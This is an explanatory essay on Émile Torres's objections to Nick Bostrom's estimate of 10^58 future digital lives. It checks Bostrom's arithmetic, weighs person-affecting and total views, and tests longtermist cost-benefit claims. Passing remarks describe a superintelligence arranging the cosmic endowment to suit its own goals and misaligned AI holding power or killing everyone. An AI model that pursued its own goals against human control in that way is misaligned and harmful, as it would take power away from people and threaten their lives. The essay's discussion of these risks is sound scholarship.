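# Torres's objection to Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 future digital lives

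## How did Bostrom arrive at 10^58 lives?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the matter and energy humanity could eventually reach would support at least 10^58 human lives if those lives ran on computers. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who used to defend longtermism and now opposes it, objects that longtermists base their priorities on speculative numbers like this one, which make present suffering look negligible. Longtermists reply that their priorities would be the same even if the number were far smaller, and some add that expected value reasoning can be applied to large, uncertain numbers.

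Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority today. Torres (2022) describes it as a "quasi-religious worldview" in which people today have a duty to create as many digital people as possible. Longtermists more often talk about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. To compare ways of reducing such risks, they commonly use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. They use the number of future lives in this calculation to measure the value of survival.

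The digital lives in Bostrom's figure are those of whole brain emulations, hypothetical computer simulations of human brains detailed enough to reproduce their minds. The emulations would draw their power from the cosmic endowment, the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use.

### From stars to lives

Bostrom did the calculation in a short box in a chapter about what a superintelligence, a machine intellect far beyond any human one, could do if nobody were able to oppose it. The box estimates how much such a superintelligence could gain.

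Bostrom first estimated how many stars a mature civilisation could reach with von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves out of whatever material they find on arrival. The number depends on the probes' speed, because the universe is expanding at an accelerating rate and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of range. He estimated that the probes could reach 6 × 10^18 stars at 50% of the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 at 99%. He calculated these counts from a satellite estimate of the density of ordinary matter, assuming that 90% of that matter is gas between the galaxies, that stars make up 15% of the mass inside galaxies, and that the average star weighs 0.7 times as much as the Sun.

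The next factor in the estimate is power. A Dyson sphere, which the physicist Freeman Dyson described in 1960, is a shell of solar collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its output. For a star like the Sun, that is about 10^26 watts.

To turn watts into computation Bostrom uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that it takes to erase one bit of information. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At around 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A computer that ran close to the limit on the output of one Dyson sphere could erase some 10^47 bits per second, and Bostrom counts each erasure as one operation. He takes a typical star to shine steadily for 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years, and he takes one emulation to need 10^18 operations per second. The rest is multiplication and one division:

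- Computing power of all reachable stars: 2 × 10^20 stars × 10^47 operations per second ≈ 10^67 operations per second
- Total over the stars' lifetime: 10^67 × 10^18 seconds = 10^85 operations
- Cost of one life of 100 subjective years: 10^18 operations per second × 3 × 10^9 seconds ≈ 10^27 operations
- Lives: 10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58

Bostrom's arithmetic holds up. He rounds at several points, but keeping the 2 and the 3 that he drops gives about 6 × 10^57, which is 10^58 to the nearest order of magnitude. The estimate does depend on the faster probes, because the same steps give about 2 × 10^56 for probes travelling at half the speed of light.

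A weaker step is that Bostrom divides 10^47, a count of bit erasures, by 10^18, a count of the operations that a brain simulation performs, as though the units were the same. A single arithmetic operation on an ordinary computer erases many bits. If each operation in an emulation required a thousand erasures, the total would drop to 10^55 lives.

Bostrom thinks that the true number is probably larger. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, would get around the Landauer limit. Computers could also wait for the universe to cool, since erasing bits takes less energy at low temperatures, or draw on energy sources other than starlight, such as dark matter. These possibilities are reasons to expect more computation from each star, but they don't increase the number of stars, which Bostrom describes as close to an upper bound. The "at least" in "at least 10^58" therefore reflects a lower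 bound on efficiency, combined with a near-maximum number of stars.

### A capacity, not a forecast

The box estimates what the resources could support, but gives no probability that any of this will happen. Bostrom treated the figure the same way in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), where he, Dafoe and Flynn wrote that the reachable stars could support about 10^35 biological lives, or 10^58 or more digital minds, if the observable universe holds no other civilisations. They also noted that these resources may be illusory if humanity is living in a simulation that ends early.

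The firmest parts of the estimate come from physics: the speed of light, the accelerating expansion of the universe, the output and lifetime of stars, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. But Bostrom notes that he is assuming current physics is right, and that the foundations of Landauer's principle, which sets that minimum energy, are somewhat in dispute.

Bostrom's calculation assumes self-copying probes and Dyson spheres, which nobody has built, and computers far more efficient than real ones. He mentions Tianhe-2, the Chinese machine that was the world's fastest when he wrote, which performed about 3.4 × 10^16 operations per second on 17.6 megawatts. That is around 5 × 10^-10 joules per operation, more than a hundred billion times the Landauer limit for one bit. Bostrom's numbers imply 10^29 emulations around each star, each running on about a milliwatt, whereas a living brain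 uses some 20 watts. He calls his assumptions about efficiency "quite conservative", which may be true relative to the ultimate limits of physics but is not true relative to anything that exists. Even with Tianhe-2's efficiency, the same calculation yields about 4 × 10^46 lives.

The estimate also assumes that there are no other civilisations. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) describes the fast spacecraft needed to settle other galaxies, which would reproduce from local resources and carry out general instructions. If such craft are possible, a single actor could launch a wave of settlement that fills every galaxy in its path. This supports Bostrom's estimate, because one civilisation could claim the whole endowment, but another civilisation could claim a large part of it first.

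*On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) gives a model in which life eventually fills most of the cosmos if civilisations can expand at a middling to high fraction of the speed of light. The model relies on the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule for reasoning from the fact of one's own existence, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Anyone who rejects the rule can reject the result. But the model does expose a tension in Bostrom's estimate, which assumes that the universe is otherwise empty. The very fast probes that put 2 × 10^20 stars within humanity's reach would do the same for other civilisations, so that assumption becomes less safe as the probes get faster.

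Bostrom's figure counts lives in the morally relevant sense only if running the right computation is enough to produce experience, whatever the hardware. He assumes this in the box, where he says that we should countenance digital minds, but he doesn't argue for it there. If the assumption is false, the 10^85 operations would contain no lives. A related worry is that a simulation running at 10^18 operations per second might reproduce a person's behaviour but leave out whatever makes the person conscious.

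He also stipulates that the emulations live "rich and happy lives" and interact with one another in virtual environments. He does not treat this as guaranteed, and the same machines could run miserable lives with the same computing power. If a single teardrop represented all the happiness in one such life, he writes, the tears could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia, and it is really important to make sure that they are tears of joy.

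Finally, 10^58 lives would exist only if humanity's descendants (or their machines) chose to create them. They would have to settle nearly every star they could reach, enclose each one, and use all of its energy to run human-like minds with lifespans of a century. They might prefer fewer people who live much longer, or minds quite unlike human ones, or they might leave most of the stars alone. Physics does not determine which they would choose. In the same chapter, Bostrom points out that a superintelligence in control of the endowment would arrange it to suit its own goals, whatever those were, and he closes by warning that "'could' is different from 'would'". His warning is about the machine's motives, but it applies equally to the estimate of 10^58 lives.

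### Bostrom's other counts

Before he arrived at 10^58, Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) what humanity loses for every year that it delays settling space. He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes the Milky Way, and assumed it has 10^13 stars. If each star supports 10^42 operations per second and each brain needs 10^17, the supercluster could run 10^38 minds at once. If a life lasts a century, every century of delay loses about 10^38 lives, or 10^29 per second. For readers who doubted digital minds, he also gave a biological estimate. With 10^10 people around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives.

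Bostrom wrote that what mattered was "not the exact numbers but the fact that they are huge". The main conclusion of his 2003 paper does not depend on these numbers. He argued that because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years, so a utilitarian should care about safety before speed. That comparison depends on how long the resources last, since the number of lives per star appears on both sides and cancels.

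In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave a total of 10^54 years of emulated life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. *Superintelligence*, published a year later, gives three totals. For people living on planets, he assumed that one star in ten has a world that is habitable or could become so, and that each world holds a billion people for a billion years. This gives 10^16 lives per planet, the same as his estimate for Earth alone, and about 10^35 altogether. Moving people into O'Neill cylinders, which are rotating habitats in open space, raises the total to perhaps 10^43, and emulation raises it to 10^58.

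| Work | What Bostrom counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| *Astronomical Waste* | Digital lives lost per century of delay, one supercluster | 10^38 |
| 2013 paper | Years of emulated life, in total | 10^54 |
| *Superintelligence* | Biological lives on planets, in total | 10^35 |
| *Superintelligence* | Biological lives including space habitats, in total | 10^43 |
| *Superintelligence* | Digital lives, in total | 10^58 |

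The 10^38 figure is a rate, while the others are totals. Over the 10^18-second lifetime of the stars, it adds up to about 3 × 10^46 lives. The remaining gap between that and 10^58 comes from different assumptions. In 2014 Bostrom counted 20 million times as many stars and credited each with 100,000 times as much computing power. He also assumed that each brain needs ten times as much computing power to run, which partly offsets those increases.

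In 2003 Bostrom gave a reason for counting only the stars in a smaller region. He explained in a footnote that the bigger the region, the less certain it is that no other civilisation will have settled much of it first. In 2014 he counted the stars in the whole reachable universe and assumed that no other civilisation would have settled much of it first.

The decision to count digital minds affects the estimate more than any of these other choices. Slower probes reduce it by a factor of about 30, and computers no better than Tianhe-2 reduce it by a factor of a few hundred billion. Replacing the emulations with people in space habitats reduces the total by a factor of 10^15, and replacing them with people on planets reduces it by a factor of 10^23. Most of the 10^23 reduction comes from density. A planet with a billion people around every tenth star averages 10^8 people per star, compared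 with 10^29 emulations. Only a small part comes from the longer lifetime that Bostrom allows the digital civilisation, 30 billion years instead of one billion.

The estimate therefore depends most on the assumption that a computer could be conscious, which is also the assumption that astronomy and engineering can do least to check. Someone who accepts every physical claim in the box but doubts this assumption should put the number of possible lives at about 10^43, and someone who also doubts the space habitats should put it at 10^35.

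## What does Torres object to?

Torres disputes the moral weight that longtermists give to numbers like Bostrom's. Most of Torres's case against longtermism would therefore hold even if all of Bostrom's assumptions about stars, computers and consciousness were true. In *Understanding “longtermism”*, an essay for Salon, Torres (2022) repeated the figure of at least 10^58 digital people, quoted Bostrom's remark that the exact numbers do not matter, and offered no rival estimate.

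Torres developed the case in 2021, first in a short book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?*, then in a July essay for Current Affairs, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, and later that year in a fuller essay for Aeon. Avital Balwit, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, wrote a rebuttal of the two essays. Torres answered the first part of it almost line by line.

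The Current Affairs essay mentions 10^58 three times, alongside six smaller counts from 10^14 to 10^54. Torres uses it again in the reply to Balwit, in Salon, and in Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics*, a 2023 primer that also gives Bostrom's older figure of 10^38 per century. The best-known case in the short book instead uses 10^54, which Torres mistakes for a number of conscious beings when it is a number of years of life. This overstates the number of people a hundredfold, but the error doesn't affect the argument.

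### The argument

Across these texts the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If humanity settles space and learns to run minds on computers, the future could hold an enormous number of people, at least 10^58 by Bostrom's estimate.
2. Longtermists hold that the failure to create a happy person is as great a loss as the death of an existing one.
3. They compare actions by expected value, so a minuscule cut in existential risk can be worth more than the lives of billions of people alive now.
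4. Any disaster from which humanity could recover then looks trivial, and powerful people gain an excuse to ignore such disasters or even to cause them.
5. But people who never come to exist lose nothing, so no number of them can outweigh harm to people who do.
6. Longtermism is therefore mistaken, and dangerous if anyone acts on it.

The first three steps describe what other people believe, and much of Torres's dispute with Balwit is about whether the description is fair. It fits some longtermists better than others. In the Truthdig primer, Torres distinguishes a moderate version of longtermism, which makes the far future one key priority among several, from a radical version, which holds that nothing matters more. The radical version is close to what philosophers call strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices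 today. The philosopher William MacAskill defended the moderate version in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Torres suspects that he did so for marketing reasons, and points out that MacAskill told a reporter he was sympathetic to the radical version.

Torres gives surprisingly little argument for the complaint that the count is speculative. Torres calls future digital people "figments of our imagination". Balwit had cited the Iroquois as an early example of concern for future generations, and Torres offers to bet that any nation of their confederacy would have laughed at Bostrom's calculation. They might have, but their laughter wouldn't be evidence about how many lives the stars could support. Torres doesn't challenge the estimate's weak points, such as its assumptions that the universe is empty and that computers can be conscious, and in the reply to Balwit even suggests that the right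 number may be infinite. This complaint is the only part of Torres's case that disputes 10^58 itself, and even if it succeeded, the smaller number that resulted might still be huge.

### People who will never exist

Torres disagrees with longtermists most deeply about the second step, which rests on an assumption that Bostrom states openly. In a passage that the philosopher Peter Singer picks out, Bostrom asks readers to assume that a life's value does not depend on "whether it already exists or is yet to be brought into existence".

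Torres objects to counting possible lives the same as actual lives, and argues against it with a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading down an empty track. If it carries on, then for complicated causal reasons five people who would otherwise have been born never will be. A bystander can divert it onto a second track, where it will kill one person. Anyone who counts possible and actual lives alike seems bound to divert the trolley, and Torres gives this as a fundamental reason for not being a longtermist.

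The example mixes two questions: which outcome is better, and whether a bystander may kill someone to bring it about. Someone could think the five births are the better outcome and still refuse to kill for them. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, separate these questions, arguing first that far-future effects dominate the value of our options and only then that this determines what we ought to do. But Torres can repair the case. Suppose the bystander doesn't have to kill anyone, but has time only to pull one person off the track or to make sure that the five births happen. If all six lives would be equally long and happy, the births are still the better outcome on Bostrom's assumption, but most people would save the person on the track.

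Torres does care about the future, and the slogan in Current Affairs is to care about the long term without being a longtermist. In another case from the reply to Balwit, Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, timed to go off in a thousand years and kill a million people. Suzy invents something that will, in a thousand years, stop a million people from being born. All two million would have had equal wellbeing, so there is no difference between Joey and Suzy under a theory that only adds up wellbeing. Torres, however, thinks that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey to stop the bomb and that torturing Suzy would be unthinkable. Both outcomes are equally far away, but Joey's victims will exist, while the people whose births Suzy prevents never will.

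Torres's fifth step is a person-affecting claim. It judges outcomes by how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create someone wrongs nobody. The opposing total view holds that an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing, so adding happy lives improves it.

Balwit replies that Torres makes humanity's lost "potential" sound abstract when it means the lives of experiencing beings. She asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth discovered they were sterile. People who wanted children would grieve, but she thinks there would be a further loss, because nobody would be left to hear music or laugh at a joke. Torres denies that there would be a further loss ("No, there wouldn't"). Nobody mourns Jack, a person who could have been born twenty years ago but never was, and Torres thinks the billions of others like Jack are no different.

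Balwit also asks whether we should ignore an asteroid due in 200 years because its victims are merely potential. The example doesn't help her much, because if humanity survives until then, the asteroid would kill actual people, and Torres has already said that their deaths matter as much as ours.

It does point to a real difficulty for Torres, though. Almost anything a society does on a large scale changes who meets whom and therefore who is born. Two centuries from now, hardly anyone alive would have existed if we had acted differently. A strict person-affecting view then has trouble explaining why burying nuclear waste carelessly would wrong the people it poisons, since those people would not have existed under a different policy. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who made this puzzle famous, called it the non-identity problem. The total view avoids it but has the awkward implication that a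 large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish. Balwit says that every known view in this area has strongly counterintuitive implications and that the total view fares no worse than its rivals. Torres acknowledges the problems with person-affecting views and offers to discuss them, but doesn't do so in the reply.

Torres and Balwit disagree about whether an uncreated life is a loss at all, so no estimate of the number of future lives could settle their dispute. Neither would have any reason to change sides if the true figure were 10^20 or 10^70, and Torres's objection would be the same if it were ten.

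### Two buttons

Torres objects that longtermism makes present suffering look negligible. Bostrom called the world wars, the Black Death and other great disasters "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, because they had not much changed the total of human suffering or happiness or determined the fate of the species. Torres replies with a choice between two red buttons. The first will save a billion living people from electrocution, and the second will lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. Torres says Bostrom has to press the second.

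Torres bases this on Bostrom's 2013 claim that, even if the 10^54 figure had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Bostrom's inputs give a much larger result. A 1% chance of 10^52 century-long lives, multiplied by a risk reduction of 10^-20, comes to 10^30 expected lives, or 10^21 times a billion.

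The second button comes out ahead when the number of future lives multiplied by the reduction in risk exceeds a billion, so the more future lives there are, the smaller the reduction can be. With 10^14 future lives, it has to be more than one in a hundred thousand, which is hardly negligible. With 10^58, one part in 10^49 is enough. Bostrom's largest figure makes the case more extreme, but Torres builds a similar case without it in Current Affairs. There the first button saves a million people, and the second makes it very slightly more likely that 10^14 people will one day live. Greaves and MacAskill had written that with 10^14 lives to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a million lives saved, so Torres concludes that they would have to flip a coin.

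Torres's practical example is climate change. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who has funded research on existential risk, said in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe at one in a thousand, compared with one in ten for superintelligent machines. Torres thinks these judgements may be correct as longtermists define existential risk, but considers the framework flawed because it treats the plight of the 18 million people whom rising seas may displace in Bangladesh as a lesser problem.

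Balwit answers that longtermists do care about climate change and are asking where the next donation will do the most good. Philanthropists already give between $5 billion and $9 billion a year to climate work and far less to other dangers. She adds that nobody would call a campaigner against genocide heartless for neglecting local homicides. Torres denies ever having said that longtermists don't care. Both are right, because Torres's claim is about a theory and not about the people Balwit defends. Under Bostrom's theory, a flood is just as terrible in itself but small relative to something else, and when money is short, people use relative size to decide who gets help.

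Torres and Balwit have the same disagreement over Nick Beckstead. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", because richer countries innovate more and so affect the future more. Torres links the passage to white supremacy. Balwit points out that other things are not equal, since donations go much further in poor countries, and that Beckstead was giving to the global poor out of a graduate student's income while he wrote the thesis. Torres thinks this shows only that the practice is better than the theory. The white supremacy charge is hard to sustain, because Beckstead ranks lives by their side effects and, as Balwit says, takes their intrinsic worth to be equal. The weaker complaint, that the theory gives poor people less claim to help through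 no fault of their own, stands. That complaint depends on the future being long, but not on any particular number of people living in it.

Torres also objects to Bostrom's definition of existential risk, and a large count matters more to this objection. If humanity lived very well at roughly today's level of technology for the next 800 million years, then died out with dignity as the oceans evaporated, Bostrom's definition would class this as an existential catastrophe, along with a nuclear war in which everyone starves. This is because humanity would have forgone almost all the lives that were possible. Bostrom's figure for Earth alone is 10^16 lives, which is one part in 10^42 of 10^58. Someone who expected no settlement of space would see nearly nothing lost. Balwit replies that many longtermists would be content with a flourishing humanity that stays on Earth, and that they want to prevent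 anyone from taking the choice away from later generations. That aim is more attractive, but it differs from filling the reachable universe with people.

### A strike on Germany

One of Torres's examples comes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. In *Here Be Dragons* (2016), Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Häggström writes that a president persuaded by Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

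The calculation in the example favours the attack only if merely possible people count. Germany has a little over 80 million inhabitants, while a one-in-a-million chance of losing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths, so the attack would be monstrous if only people now alive counted. If future lives count too, the calculation favours attacking once there are about 10^14 of them. Bostrom's figure for Earth alone is a hundred times that, so it would favour this horrifying attack even without digital minds or distant galaxies.

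According to Balwit, Häggström resents Torres's use of the passage because he supports longtermism and the excerpt would make readers think he rejects it. Torres had told Aeon's readers that Häggström "perplexingly" speaks favourably of longtermism otherwise. Häggström has some reason to be annoyed, but his support for longtermism does not weaken the example. He was warning that people who reason like Bostrom need limits on what they may do for the future. Balwit agrees, and says that longtermists, including Bostrom, have written about the danger of acting on expected value alone.

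Haydn Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, makes the larger concession that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true", but he thinks that Ord, Greaves and MacAskill have since put longtermism in a form that avoids them. He also rejects the mass surveillance that Bostrom has explored as a safeguard, because the main dangers so far have come from states and large companies, and watching individuals would do little about those.

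Torres worries about longtermism's influence as much as its logic. Elon Musk has called longtermism a close match for his philosophy, and in Current Affairs Torres argues that it gives very rich people a "moral excuse" for neglecting poverty and the climate. Balwit replies that an autocrat could hide behind almost any ideology. That is true of cynics, but Torres worries at least as much about sincere believers. Singer shares this concern and credits Torres with showing that longtermist thinking can shrink current problems "to almost nothing" while offering a rationale for doing almost anything to help humanity survive. Still, Torres mainly documents that powerful people like these ideas, and the atrocities Torres fears they could be used to justify are hypothetical.

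### Did Torres quote Bostrom fairly?

Balwit's sharpest accusation is that Torres quotes Bostrom selectively. In Current Affairs, Torres writes that within Bostrom's framework "priority number one, two, three, and four should … be to reduce existential risk". Bostrom's sentence, from *Astronomical Waste*, begins "For standard utilitarians", and the ellipsis replaces the word "consequently". Torres therefore cut both the premise and the word that marks the rest as an inference from it. Torres's defence is that the target was only the view Bostrom articulates, never his private beliefs.

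Balwit is right about the quotation. Bostrom's claim in that sentence is conditional, and the rest of the paper shows that he meant the condition. He also asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do. If nobody alive when he wrote would live to enjoy the settlement of space, he says, extinction would deprive the six billion people then living of about 40 years each, and preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern". If some of them might live that long, a person-affecting utilitarian has much stronger reasons to prevent extinction, but must weigh safety against settling space soon enough for them to benefit. Greaves and MacAskill also cite the paper as an argument about what total utilitarianism implies.

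Torres is right on a broader point. Bostrom says in the same paper that utilitarians are not the only ones who should oppose the waste, and that his argument applies to any view on which a significant part of what matters adds up across people. Elsewhere he writes, without mentioning utilitarians, that altruism is too scarce for us to "fritter it away" on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Singer takes these projects to include helping the global poor and calls the language harsh. Torres also quotes this passage, which supports the charge much better than the trimmed sentence does.

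The dispute over a second quotation is more evenly balanced. Bostrom described a collapse of civilisation from which humanity could recover as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit notes that he went on to say that perhaps we should regard both this and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Torres left that out, and replies that the phrase "unimaginably bad" plays no role in Bostrom's writing, whereas the distinction between the two kinds of disaster plays a large one. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's priorities, but including the next line would have let readers judge for themselves.

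### From counting people to replacing them

Since 2023, Torres has shifted the argument away from the number. Torres's 2023 Truthdig series, which includes the primer, presents longtermism as a descendant of twentieth-century eugenics. *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, published in Truthdig in April 2025, gives no count of future people. In it, Torres criticizes a belief that Torres finds throughout Silicon Valley, that digital beings will soon replace biological ones and, for some adherents, that they should.

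Two months later, in Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres set out a distinction that the newer argument relies on. Terminal extinction means that our species disappears forever, while final extinction means that it also leaves no successors, such as superintelligent machines. Torres applied the distinction that October in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a review of a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Torres argues that they care only about preventing final extinction, and quotes Yudkowsky as willing to sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. Yudkowsky also said that we don't face this choice. The review mentions "trillions of digital space brains" but gives no more specific count.

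In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, an essay for The Nation, Torres (2026) calls the belief "digital eschatology" and discusses OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's hope that people will merge with machines. Torres objects here that living people will lose their place in the world, which would be just as bad if only a thousand machines took over.

The change also creates a problem for Torres, who argued in 2021 that the digital people could not outweigh anyone because they were imaginary. If companies are about to build them, and they turn out to be conscious, they will exist, and Torres has written that we should care equally about people whenever they exist. Torres could answer that such beings would not be people, or that nobody has a duty to create them. The second answer is still consistent with a person-affecting view, but it does not settle how to treat these beings once they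 exist.

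## Would longtermist priorities survive a much smaller number?

Longtermists could abandon the 10^58 estimate and still argue that preventing extinction matters more than almost anything else. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that it was enough for the numbers to be huge. Ten years later, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* estimated the number of future lives if people never leave Earth or run minds on computers.

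Bostrom assumed that Earth can sustain a billion people at a time and, following Parfit, that it will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If each life lasts a century, there is time for 10^7 successive populations of 10^9 people, or 10^16 lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^-8, is therefore worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people.

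This version doesn't depend on Dyson spheres, conscious computers or whether anyone else lives in the universe, so Torres's complaint about imaginary digital people doesn't apply. But Bostrom still counts people who may never exist as heavily as people alive now, and he assumes that if humanity escapes extinction once, it will last the full billion years. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, opens a series on inflated estimates by quoting this passage. The millionth of a percentage point is also only an illustration, and nobody knows how to check whether a project has lowered the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million.

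### How many people should we expect?

Bostrom's 10^58 is the number of people who could exist, whereas an expected value calculation needs the average over all possible futures. Newberry (2021) draws this distinction in *How many lives does the future hold?* and tries to estimate the average.

He starts with Earth. From the record of other species and natural disasters, he takes a million years as a reasonable lifespan for humanity, and the UN expects the world's population to level off at around 11 billion. That makes 10^4 centuries with about 10^10 lives in each, or 10^14 lives. Bostrom's figure for the same planet is a hundred times larger because he let humanity survive a thousand times longer, though with fewer people. Newberry then estimates how many lives there would be if people filled larger regions:

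| Region | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |
| All reachable galaxies | 10^45 | 10^54 |

Newberry's overall estimate is about 10^30 expected future lives. That is oddly low given his own table, where a one-in-ten-thousand chance of people filling the Milky Way would already imply 10^32. He also imagines a sceptic who sees a one-in-ten-thousand chance of people filling the Solar System and rules out anything bigger. He reports 10^28 expected lives for this sceptic, but the inputs he lists multiply to only about 10^23.

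Greaves and MacAskill borrow most of these scenarios in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* and explain why doubt reduces the expected number of future people so little. A 50% chance that nobody else is ever born only halves it. A 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, instead of ten billion per century for one million, multiplies it by a hundred. Their main estimate is 10^24, which they think is too low, and they also give smaller ones of 10^18 and 10^14. The 10^14 estimate gives no weight to digital minds or life in space.

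With this kind of averaging, 10^58 can still dominate the result. Someone who gives Bostrom's figure one chance in a trillion of being right should expect at least 10^46 lives, and their beliefs about Earth or the Solar System barely change that total. Greaves and MacAskill sympathise with readers who don't want the whole case for longtermism to depend on tiny credences in speculative futures. For those readers, 10^14 is the only real test, because even 10^18 could come from a one-in-a-billion chance of filling the Solar System.

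### How small can the number get?

Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on extinction risk with insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Dividing 0.025 by the amount that $100 takes off the risk of extinction gives the number of future lives at which the two are equally good. Their estimates imply these break-even points:

| Spending | Cut in risk per $100 | Break-even number of future lives |
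|---|---|---|
| NASA's asteroid survey, up to 2012 | 5 × 10^-16 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 2.8 × 10^-19 | 9 × 10^16 |
| Stronger health systems against pandemics | 1.8 × 10^-16 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
| AI safety research and policy | 10^-12 | 2.5 × 10^10 |

With 10^24 future lives, everything in the table easily beats bednets. With 10^14, the old asteroid survey does twice as well as bednets, but nobody can fund it again. Pandemic spending falls slightly short of bednets, and new asteroid detection falls short by a factor of almost a thousand. With Bostrom's 10^16, pandemic spending beats bednets, but new asteroid detection still falls short by a factor of nine.

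On the most cautious count of future lives, the case for strong longtermism depends on AI. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century, below the 1–10% they report as typical of expert judgement. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent the catastrophe in 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen. Together, these estimates imply that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by 10^-12. The break-even point is then only 25 billion future lives, about three times the number of people alive today.

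The apparent robustness of this result depends on the 1% figure, and Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for estimates of this kind. The intervention that does best on a small count is therefore the one whose effects they know least about. The asteroid estimate, by contrast, draws on a real survey with a known cost.

A larger count of future lives leaves more room for error about what the spending achieves. With 10^14 lives to come, Greaves and MacAskill could be overestimating the effect of AI spending by a factor of 4,000 and it would still match bednets. With 10^24, they could be wrong by a factor of 40 trillion. Bostrom's remark that the exact numbers don't matter is therefore true only if we have a fair idea of what the spending achieves. The less we know about that, the more the conclusion depends on how many future lives we assume.

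Greaves and MacAskill add that a large future is not enough by itself, because the effects of most actions might fade long before most of those people live. They look for changes that last, and extinction is the clearest case, since humanity is very unlikely to evolve again. They also think that a superintelligence with bad goals could hold power for as long as civilisation survives. It might create a huge population of its own, so part of the case for AI safety concerns how well future lives go, not how many there are.

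Using a smaller number does less to address Torres's complaint about present suffering. If 10^14 people are still to come, reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save an expected 10^11 lives, more than ten times the number of people now alive.

### What if only people alive now count?

Longtermists can also reply that the dangers they worry about might kill people alive today, so there is a case for preventing them that doesn't depend on future people. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad), Shulman and Thornley apply to these dangers the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for things like road safety.

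Shulman and Thornley begin with Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and the world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

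Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the calculation goes like this:

- American lives saved in expectation: 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 181,500
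- Value at $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range: about $1.27 trillion
- Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years: about $646 billion
- Share that goes to Americans alive in 2025: about 80%, or $517 billion

The package passes the cost-benefit test even if nobody born after 2025 matters. Shulman and Thornley deliberately use assumptions that count against it. They charge all the costs at the start, count the benefits only at the end of the decade and leave out benefits to foreigners. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At that reduction, using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

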